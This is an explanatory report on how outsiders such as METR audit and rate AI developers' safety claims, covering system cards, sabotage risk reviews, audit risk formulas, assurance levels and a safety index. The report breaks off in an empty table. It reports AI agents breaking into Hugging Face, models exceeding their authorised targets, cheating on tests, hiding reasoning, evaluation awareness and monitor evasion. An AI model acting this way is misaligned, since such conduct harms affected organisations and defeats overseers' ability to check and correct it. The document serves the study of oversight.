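# Independent rating and auditing of AI developers' safety claims

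## What safety claims do AI developers make, and who checks them?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish claims about how dangerous a model could be, how well its safeguards work, and how they decide whether to release the next one. Customers, investors and governments act on these claims, but have mostly had little to rely on besides the companies' word. In an independent assessment, an outside body tests the claims against evidence, much as a financial auditor tests a company's accounts.

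AI developers make most of their safety claims in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it performed in tests of its abilities, behaviour and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing company policy that sets danger thresholds in advance and commits the company to certain protections once a model reaches them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has a chapter on evaluations under the RSP and a section on external testing. Details of how a developer reached its results can be scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and there are no common rules for what an outside evaluator's report must include.

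Outside checking became urgent in 2026 after a series of incidents. In July, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that admissions of similar cases followed, including the hacking of an Australian government website. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and six firms signed a voluntary White House Accord that includes independent assessment. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The same week, OpenAI named its first four outside assessors.

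### Claims about models, safeguards and organisations

A safety claim is a developer's statement about a model's dangers, its safeguards or the company's own safety practice that is specific enough for someone to check. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called Astra its most aligned model, which is too vague to check. It then gave test results, which are specific enough to count as a safety claim. In a test that OpenAI devised after the Hugging Face incident, models faced difficult or impossible tasks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra did so in 0% of cases. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The claim therefore covers only one set of tests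 and does not promise that Astra will behave the same way at work.

Claims about a model often take the form "this model has not crossed that threshold". Anthropic made one in its August 2026 risk report, a document in which it argues how much danger its models pose. It stated that its models had not yet reached the point of dramatically accelerating AI research. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarised the two conditions that the RSP sets for that threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. And the automation of research by AI, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. By the time it gets there, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development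 closely, as the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explained. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this claim and did not confirm it. At Anthropic's invitation, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Rodriguez reported METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In the filing for its planned stock-market listing,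 Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The comparison is still open to dispute, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold concerns capabilities overall, and the lower end of METR's interval is well below two. METR's estimate also describes October, so Anthropic's August statement may have been true when it was made. METR disclosed at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the matter by checking that evidence themselves.

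An assessor can also criticize a developer's argument without claiming that its conclusion is false. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's case rested partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions.

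Developers claim that their safeguards work, for example that a filter blocks dangerous requests or a monitor catches a misbehaving agent. These claims differ from claims about the model itself. Anthropic's September release, for instance, came in two configurations. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for the pair that Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A finding about what the underlying model can do applies to both versions, while a finding that the additional safeguards let some dangerous requests through applies only to Fable.

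OpenAI similarly claims that Astra is significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. It cited offline tests and jailbreak attempts by its own people and by outsiders. This is at most partial confirmation, because outsiders made some of the attempts but OpenAI drew the conclusion. OpenAI made a bolder claim with less support when it stated before the launch that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It based this claim on retrospective testing, which no outsider appears to have publicly repeated. Outsiders can do such work when a company lets them. METR's *Featured Research*, for example, includes a March 2026 exercise in which METR attacked Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents.

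Organisational claims concern what the company does, such as whether it follows its own policy. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI said that it secures the model internally by monitoring every run in full, including the model's written reasoning. It also said that it requires an alignment evaluation before internal use, and that this evaluation can block that use. Verifying these claims would require logs, dated records and conversations with staff, because questioning the finished model could not confirm them. Outside confirmation is pending at best. ITPro reported that METR has agreed to assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

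Public documents are sometimes enough to catch a discrepancy. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic had reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model previously met the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, but now it must be able to substitute for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists, which is harder to do. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic called this change a revision, but in the system card it called it a clarification. A statement that no threshold has been crossed means less if the company can change the threshold, so an assessor has to check which version of the policy was in force.

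The three kinds of claim also depend on one another. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that outside evaluators organise their work around verifying or falsifying developers' claims. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo has agreed on to test at OpenAI. Three concern the model: training gave it no incentive to subvert its developer, strong testing does not elicit subversion, and it has not attempted subversion during internal use. The fourth concerns a safeguard and states that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion. If the fourth is false, the claim about internal use loses much of its support, because undetectable attempts look the same in the records as no attempts.

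### Auditors, rating bodies and underwriters

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that it would not be enough for developers to publish more. Some of the relevant details are rightly confidential, since criminals or competitors could use them, and many need an expert to interpret. The company also has a conflict of interest, because it decides whether a model is safe enough while racing to release it. They proposed that outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify specific claims and evaluate the company's practices against standards.

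Other industries have three established trades that judge companies from outside. They differ in who hires them and in what a mistake costs them.

| | Auditor | Rating body | Underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires it | Usually the company under examination | In credit rating, usually the company that issues the debt; some raters work uninvited, on money from donors or subscribers | The company that wants insurance, or that wants to sell shares or bonds |
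| Who relies on it | Investors, lenders, customers, regulators | Anyone who needs to compare companies | The underwriter itself, which has its own money at stake; buyers of the securities |
| What it produces | An opinion on stated claims, with a level of confidence | A grade on a common scale | A price and conditions, or a refusal |
| What it loses if wrong | Reputation, lawsuits, possibly its licence | Mostly reputation | Insurance payouts; for a bank, unsold securities and lawsuits from investors |

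Underwriters have the most direct reason to examine a developer's safety claims closely, but they have no duty to publish their findings beyond what securities law requires in an offering. Auditors and raters do publish their findings, but the companies they assess commonly pay them.

All three trades are at an early stage in AI. Jacek Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard exists for a rigorous audit, though Miles Brundage and colleagues have proposed a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence an audit supports. Insurers might create demand for audits. Brundage told Jeremy Kahn in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that insurers could require them before covering AI developers or firms that run key processes on AI. For now, specialist evaluators do most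 of the checking. They test claims as an auditor would, but without an agreed standard and usually without issuing a formal opinion.

These are the bodies that matter most, from the evaluators to the one insurance firm:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a donation-funded nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what AI models can do unaided and reviews developers' risk reports.
- Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, that is, covertly work against their developers.
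- Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab under the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, studies how models behave and how that behaviour changes with the user.
- Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is Brundage's think tank; it develops auditing standards and runs pilots but does not aim to become a large auditor.
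- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models, often before their release.
- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes grades for the leading developers in its AI Safety Index.
- SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well developers manage risk.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) writes a standard for AI agents and links insurance cover to it.

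Staff from six of these nine bodies helped to write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and AIUC is among the donors that Brundage named in *The Launch of AVERI*. The leading proposal for auditing AI developers therefore comes largely from people whose organisations could do the auditing or profit from it. This is a reason to look for evidence from other industries too, though it is not an argument against what the proposal says.

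### Discovery and reporting

Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, gave a definition in 1981 that suits all of these bodies. In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* she defined the quality of an audit as the probability, in the market's estimation, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. As a formula:

quality = P(discovers the problem) × P(reports it, once discovered)

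The chance that an assessor exposes a problem is its chance of finding the problem multiplied by its chance of reporting what it finds, so strength in one cannot make up for a near absence of the other. If an assessor finds 90% of problems and reports 30% of those, outsiders hear of 27%. Raising discovery by ten points brings that to 30%, while raising reporting by ten points brings it to 36%. DeAngelo's definition uses the market's estimate of this combined chance, but we are concerned here with the actual chance, which can differ a good deal from an assessor's reputation. Her definition also leaves out false alarms, though people would soon stop listening to an assessor that raised one every month.

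Access mainly affects what evaluators can discover. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before release but received four. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and had no chance of finding problems outside the reduced scope.

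Payment mainly affects what assessors report, since an assessor that depends on a client's fee has a reason to soften bad news. METR refuses payment from developers for this reason. However, it has disclosed, in a statement quoted by NPR, that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Access that a company can withdraw at will creates a somewhat similar incentive to a fee.

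Personal ties with a developer's staff can help auditors find problems, but they can also weaken auditors' independence. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, also wants auditors to have access to people above all. But he warned Krywko that once auditors have a desk in the building and go to the Friday drinks, staff become "almost your friends", and criticism gets harder.

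## How does an auditor test a safety claim?

Financial auditors work in a fairly fixed order. They establish what the company claims and the standard for judging it, decide how large an error would have to be to matter, test the company's own controls, gather evidence, weigh it and issue an opinion. AI auditors have no agreed procedure yet, but the same order suits their work. In a review published in October 2025, for example, METR examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of sabotage, with access to non-public material. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels.

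### The claim and the criterion

Anthropic's claim concerned misaligned actions, which a model takes on its own against its developer's intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. The report described nine routes to sabotage, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and gave three general reasons for thinking that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to take any of them. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

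METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged each of these statements separately. METR objected that the second was imprecise, because Anthropic had not said how complex a task had to be before the model could no longer hide its reasoning. It suggested stating the limit as a task length. An auditor could then try to refute the claim by finding a task at least that long on which the model did hide its reasoning.

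The auditor also needs a criterion, a standard for judging the claim. Financial auditors judge a company's accounts by accounting rules that the company did not write. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors judge a developer by its own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The developer's own policies are the easiest to apply, but the developer can rewrite them, as Anthropic did with its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. "Very low risk" has no agreed meaning in any of the three, so METR judged whether Anthropic's evidence and reasoning supported the conclusion.

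### Which errors matter

Auditors call an error material if it could change the decision of someone who relies on the statement. For company accounts they usually begin with a sum of money, often around 5% of profit before tax. Safety claims have no such unit. METR graded its objections by their effect on Anthropic's main conclusion:

- A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion.
- A significant issue adds meaningful uncertainty about some part of the argument but leaves the conclusion standing.
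- A critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion.

METR's final review listed nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and Anthropic addressed many of them by revising its report or supplying more information.

A financial auditor adds up the errors that a company leaves uncorrected, because ten small errors may together be material. Three significant objections to an argument are much harder to add up. METR gave its overall judgement in words, and found the evidence for the most important parts of the report rigorous enough in total.

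### The company's controls

A control is a procedure a company uses to prevent or catch its own mistakes. In a finance department, it might be a rule that large payments need two signatures. At an AI developer, it might be a release gate, which blocks a launch until the model has passed certain tests, or a monitor that scans the actions of AI agents. Auditors test controls early because they can do less checking of their own where the controls work.

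METR asked Anthropic how it knew its monitors were accurate, and Anthropic shared evidence. METR also considered running the monitors on its own dataset of agent behaviour, but dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviours in the dataset did not closely match those the monitors were meant to detect. METR recommended that Anthropic measure how much misbehaviour its monitors catch by testing them on models deliberately trained to misbehave.

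A control's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assessed Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, recommended that the company expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% to closer to 100%. Suppose a monitor checks a random tenth of all sessions and detects every bad act in them. It would have a 10% chance of catching a single bad act. If the model misbehaved in five sessions, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and with 20 sessions it would be 88%. Such a monitor is useful for detecting repeated misbehaviour, but it would probably miss a single instance.

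### How much evidence is enough?

Financial auditors have a formula for deciding how hard to look, called the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves a claim that contains a material error. Inherent risk is the chance that the claim would contain such an error if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls would miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would then miss it too.

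Suppose an auditor wants an audit risk of at most 5%. It sets inherent risk at 0.8, because the claim is difficult to get right, and control risk at 0.5. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, which means the auditor can miss at most one error in eight. If the company does not let the auditor test its controls, the auditor has to assume that they catch nothing and set control risk at 1. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.8 = 0.0625, or one error in sixteen, so the auditor has to do more work of its own.

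The 5% is a share of all claims audited, so the share of approved claims that are wrong is higher. In the first example, 40 of every 100 claims reach the auditor with a material error. The auditor misses five of these and approves them along with the 60 correct claims, so five of 65 approvals are wrong, or about 8%. In the second example, if the controls catch nothing, 80 of every 100 claims reach the auditor with a material error. The auditor again misses five but approves only 20 correct claims, so five of 25 approvals are wrong, or 20%. Both figures assume that the auditor raises no false alarms and reports every error it finds. The auditor meets the same 5% target in both cases, but its approval is much less reliable in the second.

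Nobody can yet put defensible numbers on these terms for an AI company. Estimating inherent risk requires a record of how often similar claims have turned out to be wrong, but outsiders have checked few safety claims and each new model differs from the last. To estimate control risk, someone would have to measure how often the company's monitors and release gates fail, and repeat the measurement whenever the company changed them.

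Detection risk is the hardest to estimate. An auditor checking invoices can use the sample size to calculate the chance of missing errors that occur at a given rate. But an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than usual. If so, many more tests of the same kind may provide little extra evidence. Errors that get past the company's controls are also likely to be the hardest for the auditor to find, because a model that can evade the company's monitor has a good chance of evading the auditor's test.

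Even in finance, auditors often rate the terms as high, medium or low instead of giving figures. The formula is still useful for AI in this looser form. For example, if an AI developer says its monitors are confidential, the auditor must either test the model more thoroughly or express less confidence.

### Evidence that the company does not control

The quantity of evidence matters less if all of it comes from the company under audit. Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold €1.9 billion in trustee accounts, and the accounting firm EY approved its financial statements for years. According to later press reports, EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard instead of getting confirmation directly from the bank. In June 2020, the two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money by then said the documents were false, and Wirecard filed for insolvency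 that month.

Brundage and colleagues cite Wirecard, like Enron, as a warning about auditors that depend on a few large clients. The case also shows the limits of evidence supplied by the company being audited. More documents from Wirecard could not have shown that the money existed, because anyone willing to lie about the money could also have forged them. A direct answer from the bank could easily have settled the question.

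The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outsiders gather evidence about AI models. The Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes three purposes:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Outsiders may rerun its tests, examine whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, or trace the reasoning from the results to the conclusion.
- Robustness means testing the same claims by methods of the assessor's own choosing, including attempts to break through the safeguards.
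- Supplementation means adding expertise or staff to the developer's own testing.

Rerunning a developer's test can reveal programming errors that a description of the test would not show, but any flaw in the test's design will also affect the assessor's results. An assessor that uses its own methods produces evidence that the developer did not prepare, although it still depends on the developer to supply the right model. Supplementing the developer's tests is useful to the developer, but an assessor that helped build a test is badly placed to audit the claim that rests on it.

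METR's 2025 review relied mostly on the third kind of confirmation, in which the assessor traces the developer's reasoning. METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, samples from Opus 4's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model was below its threshold for autonomy. It asked further questions in writing and on calls. METR also used its own earlier measurements of the length of tasks Claude models could complete, and Anthropic allowed it to speak to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

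For much of the rest, METR relied on Anthropic's attestations. It sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that no one had trained the model to conceal relevant abilities or seen it deliberately underperform in tests. METR wanted to compare the company's answers with those of employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistency.

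METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in training methods. Anthropic relied on these estimates to rule out a dramatic jump in ability from an earlier model to Opus 4. If a developer rents its computing power, its nearest equivalent to Wirecard's bank may be the cloud provider. An auditor could at least use the provider's records to check whether the total computing power matches the developer's account of its training runs.

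One of METR's questions exposed a mistake. Developers and assessors often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

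This was an unintentional misstatement, which auditors call an error to distinguish it from fraud, or deliberate deception. Asking for details is a good way to find errors, because an honest company goes back and checks. But a dishonest company could have repeated its first answer, and METR would have had little way of knowing. To catch fraud, auditors need evidence that the company cannot tailor to the audit, such as records that it cannot alter without being noticed.

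### The opinion

After gathering its evidence, METR still had three significant disagreements with Anthropic. METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to act on bad goals without putting them into words, so its chain of thought would look innocent. It thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out that evaluation awareness had distorted its alignment tests. Anthropic had also not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data.

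METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. This was reasonable in 2025, but as models become more capable, the second reason weakens and the objections about hidden reasoning and evaluation awareness get stronger.

An auditor's opinion should tell readers how confident the auditor is. Financial auditors and reviewers offer two standard levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state with high confidence, though not certainty, that the claim is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work, much of it asking questions and looking for implausible figures, and state only that they found nothing to suggest that the claim is wrong.

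Brundage and colleagues wrote sample conclusions for AI audits that show the same difference. At the lowest level, an auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. One level up, the auditor might report that it reproduced the company's tests and confirmed the company followed its release gate.

An auditor can also decline to approve a claim. Financial auditors qualify their opinion, or refuse to give one, when they cannot obtain enough evidence. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to go further and, when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, count the refusal as evidence against it. Otherwise a company could do better by hiding a problem than by letting the auditor see it.

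### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues extended the idea of limited and reasonable assurance with their AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, auditors take less on trust and examine more of the company. The estimates of readiness date from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Main methods | What auditors could still miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Own tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on safeguards; reading documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
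| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; extensive attacks; checking that the tested model is the one in use; release records; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Continuous monitoring of models and computing power; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion between several parties | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
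| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They conceded that some other fields would not count work at AAL-1 as an audit. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they draw their conclusions mainly from direct evidence but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to catch most concealment only at AAL-3 and above.

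An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though these estimates are very uncertain. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Large AI developers can easily afford that, so the bigger obstacles are probably the sensitive access that auditors need and the shortage of tested methods.

### Right about a part, wrong about the company

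An auditor can examine one model correctly and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging the whole from a part an "abstraction error", and they describe four ways it happens.

The first is portfolio blindness, when auditors examine the best-known or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. Developers also run research models, early versions and internal tools, some with wider permissions than the public product. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Even if that is right, an auditor who had examined only those products could have given them a correct and favourable opinion shortly before the break-in.

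Configuration drift occurs when the system changes after the audit, or never matched the version the auditor tested. A company may keep the same model but loosen a filter or give the model a new tool, and the auditor's finding may then no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse when one of them fails.

Safe parts can form an unsafe whole, a problem called non-compositional safety. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but still help cause harm when other software splits the work into many steps. Conversely, strong safeguards around a worrying model can keep the risk low.

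A boundary mismatch occurs when a company protects its public service well but secures its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) poorly. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the service's filters, so auditors who tested only the public service would underestimate the risk.

METR's 2025 review covered internal use as well as public products, but only for two particular models. METR (2025) later planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole. Assessing a whole company is not always enough either. In its review for Opus 4.6, METR argued that Anthropic's conclusion about similar future models also depended on how other developers used them. If another major AI developer ran a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards, the model might have better opportunities for sabotage there than at Anthropic.

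### METR's reviews in 2026

METR reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 in February and March 2026. It asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two major disagreements were that it thought the model's awareness of being evaluated weakened the evidence of good alignment, and that Anthropic had very little evidence that the model's abilities were too limited for sabotage. METR had found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its tests, against five for the previous model, although its detection methods were not identical.

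Anthropic also disclosed privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems, and that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. This made the model somewhat less worrying, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Financial auditors similarly treat an error in one account as evidence about the controls that should have prevented it.

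Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6 was a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

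In May, METR pointed out that one of the five respondents had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), in a version that takes into account the corrections METR expected from Anthropic, explains why the remaining answers were weak evidence too. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. Even a unanimous result therefore could not establish that the risk was very low. METR proposed adding an option for less than 1%. It also worried that employees might feel pressure to give reassuring answers when Anthropic contacted them again. It had no reason to expect strong pressure in this case, but it had seen only summaries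 of the conversations.

METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It relied substantially on evidence from outside Anthropic: its own tests, and the months in which the public had used Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. EY lacked this kind of outside evidence when it audited Wirecard. But evidence from public use isn't available before release, when the developer is deciding whether to release a model or is already using it internally.

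Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report followed in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. The other review was part of the 11-week study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and its reviewers had much deeper access. That study was closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 in length and access.

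In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic was wrong when it said in August that it had not reached the threshold. Because METR had the private risk report as well as the public one, it could compare them. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

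The terms of publication also improved. Anthropic could veto publication of the March, May and October reviews, though it never did. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In the same period, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, and OpenAI also arranged embedded assessments.

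### Is the science good enough for an opinion?

Some critics doubt that anyone can give a meaningful opinion on an AI model yet. NPR reported that many questions about evaluation science remain open. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that, without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is a deeper problem that accountants do not face.

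The objection is right about reasonable assurance on broad claims such as "this model will not sabotage its developer", because no one knows how to gather enough evidence to give it. But an auditor can give a narrower opinion and state its limits. For each important claim about Opus 4.6, METR recorded how far it agreed. It entered "Uncertain" for Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR could defend that answer with the science available, and readers could see which part of the argument to distrust.

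Weak tests undermine the developer's claim as much as the auditor's opinion. If a survey of 16 employees cannot show that a model is safe, then the developer has not shown it either, and an auditor can point this out without a better test. Many organisational claims do not depend on evaluation science. For example, auditors can check whether a company ran a required test before a launch by looking at dated records, which they have long experience with.

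Readers may not notice an audit's limits. Brundage and colleagues note that much of the public believes a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors promise much less. Similarly, if an AI auditor writes that it found no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing, the developer's customers may take this to mean that independent experts have declared the model safe.

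## How would a rating body grade a developer's safety?

A rating body reduces its judgement of each company to a grade, so that customers and investors can compare companies without reading a long audit report on each one. Credit rating agencies have graded borrowers for more than a century, and anyone can check their grades against the defaults that followed. Two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, now grade AI developers, but nobody can check their grades in the same way yet.

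### How agencies make and check a credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. The borrower usually requests and pays for the rating, which many people blame for the inflated grades of mortgage securities before 2008. The agency appoints a lead analyst, who reads the published accounts, meets the managers and sees confidential material such as forecasts and borrowing plans. The analyst then proposes a grade to a committee, which votes on it so that the decision doesn't rest on one person who may have grown close to the managers. The borrower hears the result before publication and can appeal if it has new information.

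The scale used by S&P, one of the largest agencies, runs from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC to D, for default, with pluses and minuses in between. Grades of BBB- and above count as investment grade. After publication, the analyst keeps monitoring the company, a process agencies call surveillance, and the committee can change the grade at any time, for example after a takeover or a large lawsuit.

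Every year the agency compares its past grades with actual defaults. S&P Global reports that 0.34% of companies rated AAA defaulted within five years, in data from 1981 to 2024. Sheridan (2026), writing for a bond broker and drawing on S&P's study for 2025, gives five-year rates of 0.41% for companies rated A- and 2.31% for those rated BBB-. Most defaults are among companies with the lowest grades. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) reports that 130 companies rated at the start of 2024 defaulted during the year, and 97 of them had started it in the CCC/C category.

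These figures test whether the grades put borrowers in the right order and how often borrowers with a given grade actually default, which is called calibration. An agency can rank borrowers well and still be badly calibrated. S&P's five-year default rate for AAA structured finance, which includes mortgage securities, is 3.49%, about ten times the rate for AAA companies. Investors who assumed that the letters meant the same for both were badly wrong, and only the record of defaults could show by how much. Giving an AI developer a B also applies a familiar letter to a new kind of risk.

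### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Summer 2026 edition is the fourth. These are the domains:

- Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing and rewards for people who find flaws.
- Current Harms (nine) covers results on public safety benchmarks, the strength of safeguards, watermarking, privacy, major incidents and military use.
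- Safety Frameworks (four) covers how a company's published framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks.
- Existential Safety (four) covers strategy and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (four) covers the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (ten) covers what the company publishes about its models, its reports of incidents and its stance on regulation.

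The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and outside research. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven experts then graded the companies. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance researcher Robert Trager and Sneha Revanur, who runs the campaign group Encode. The experts graded only domains in their own field and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. Each letter grade corresponds to a number, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

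| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
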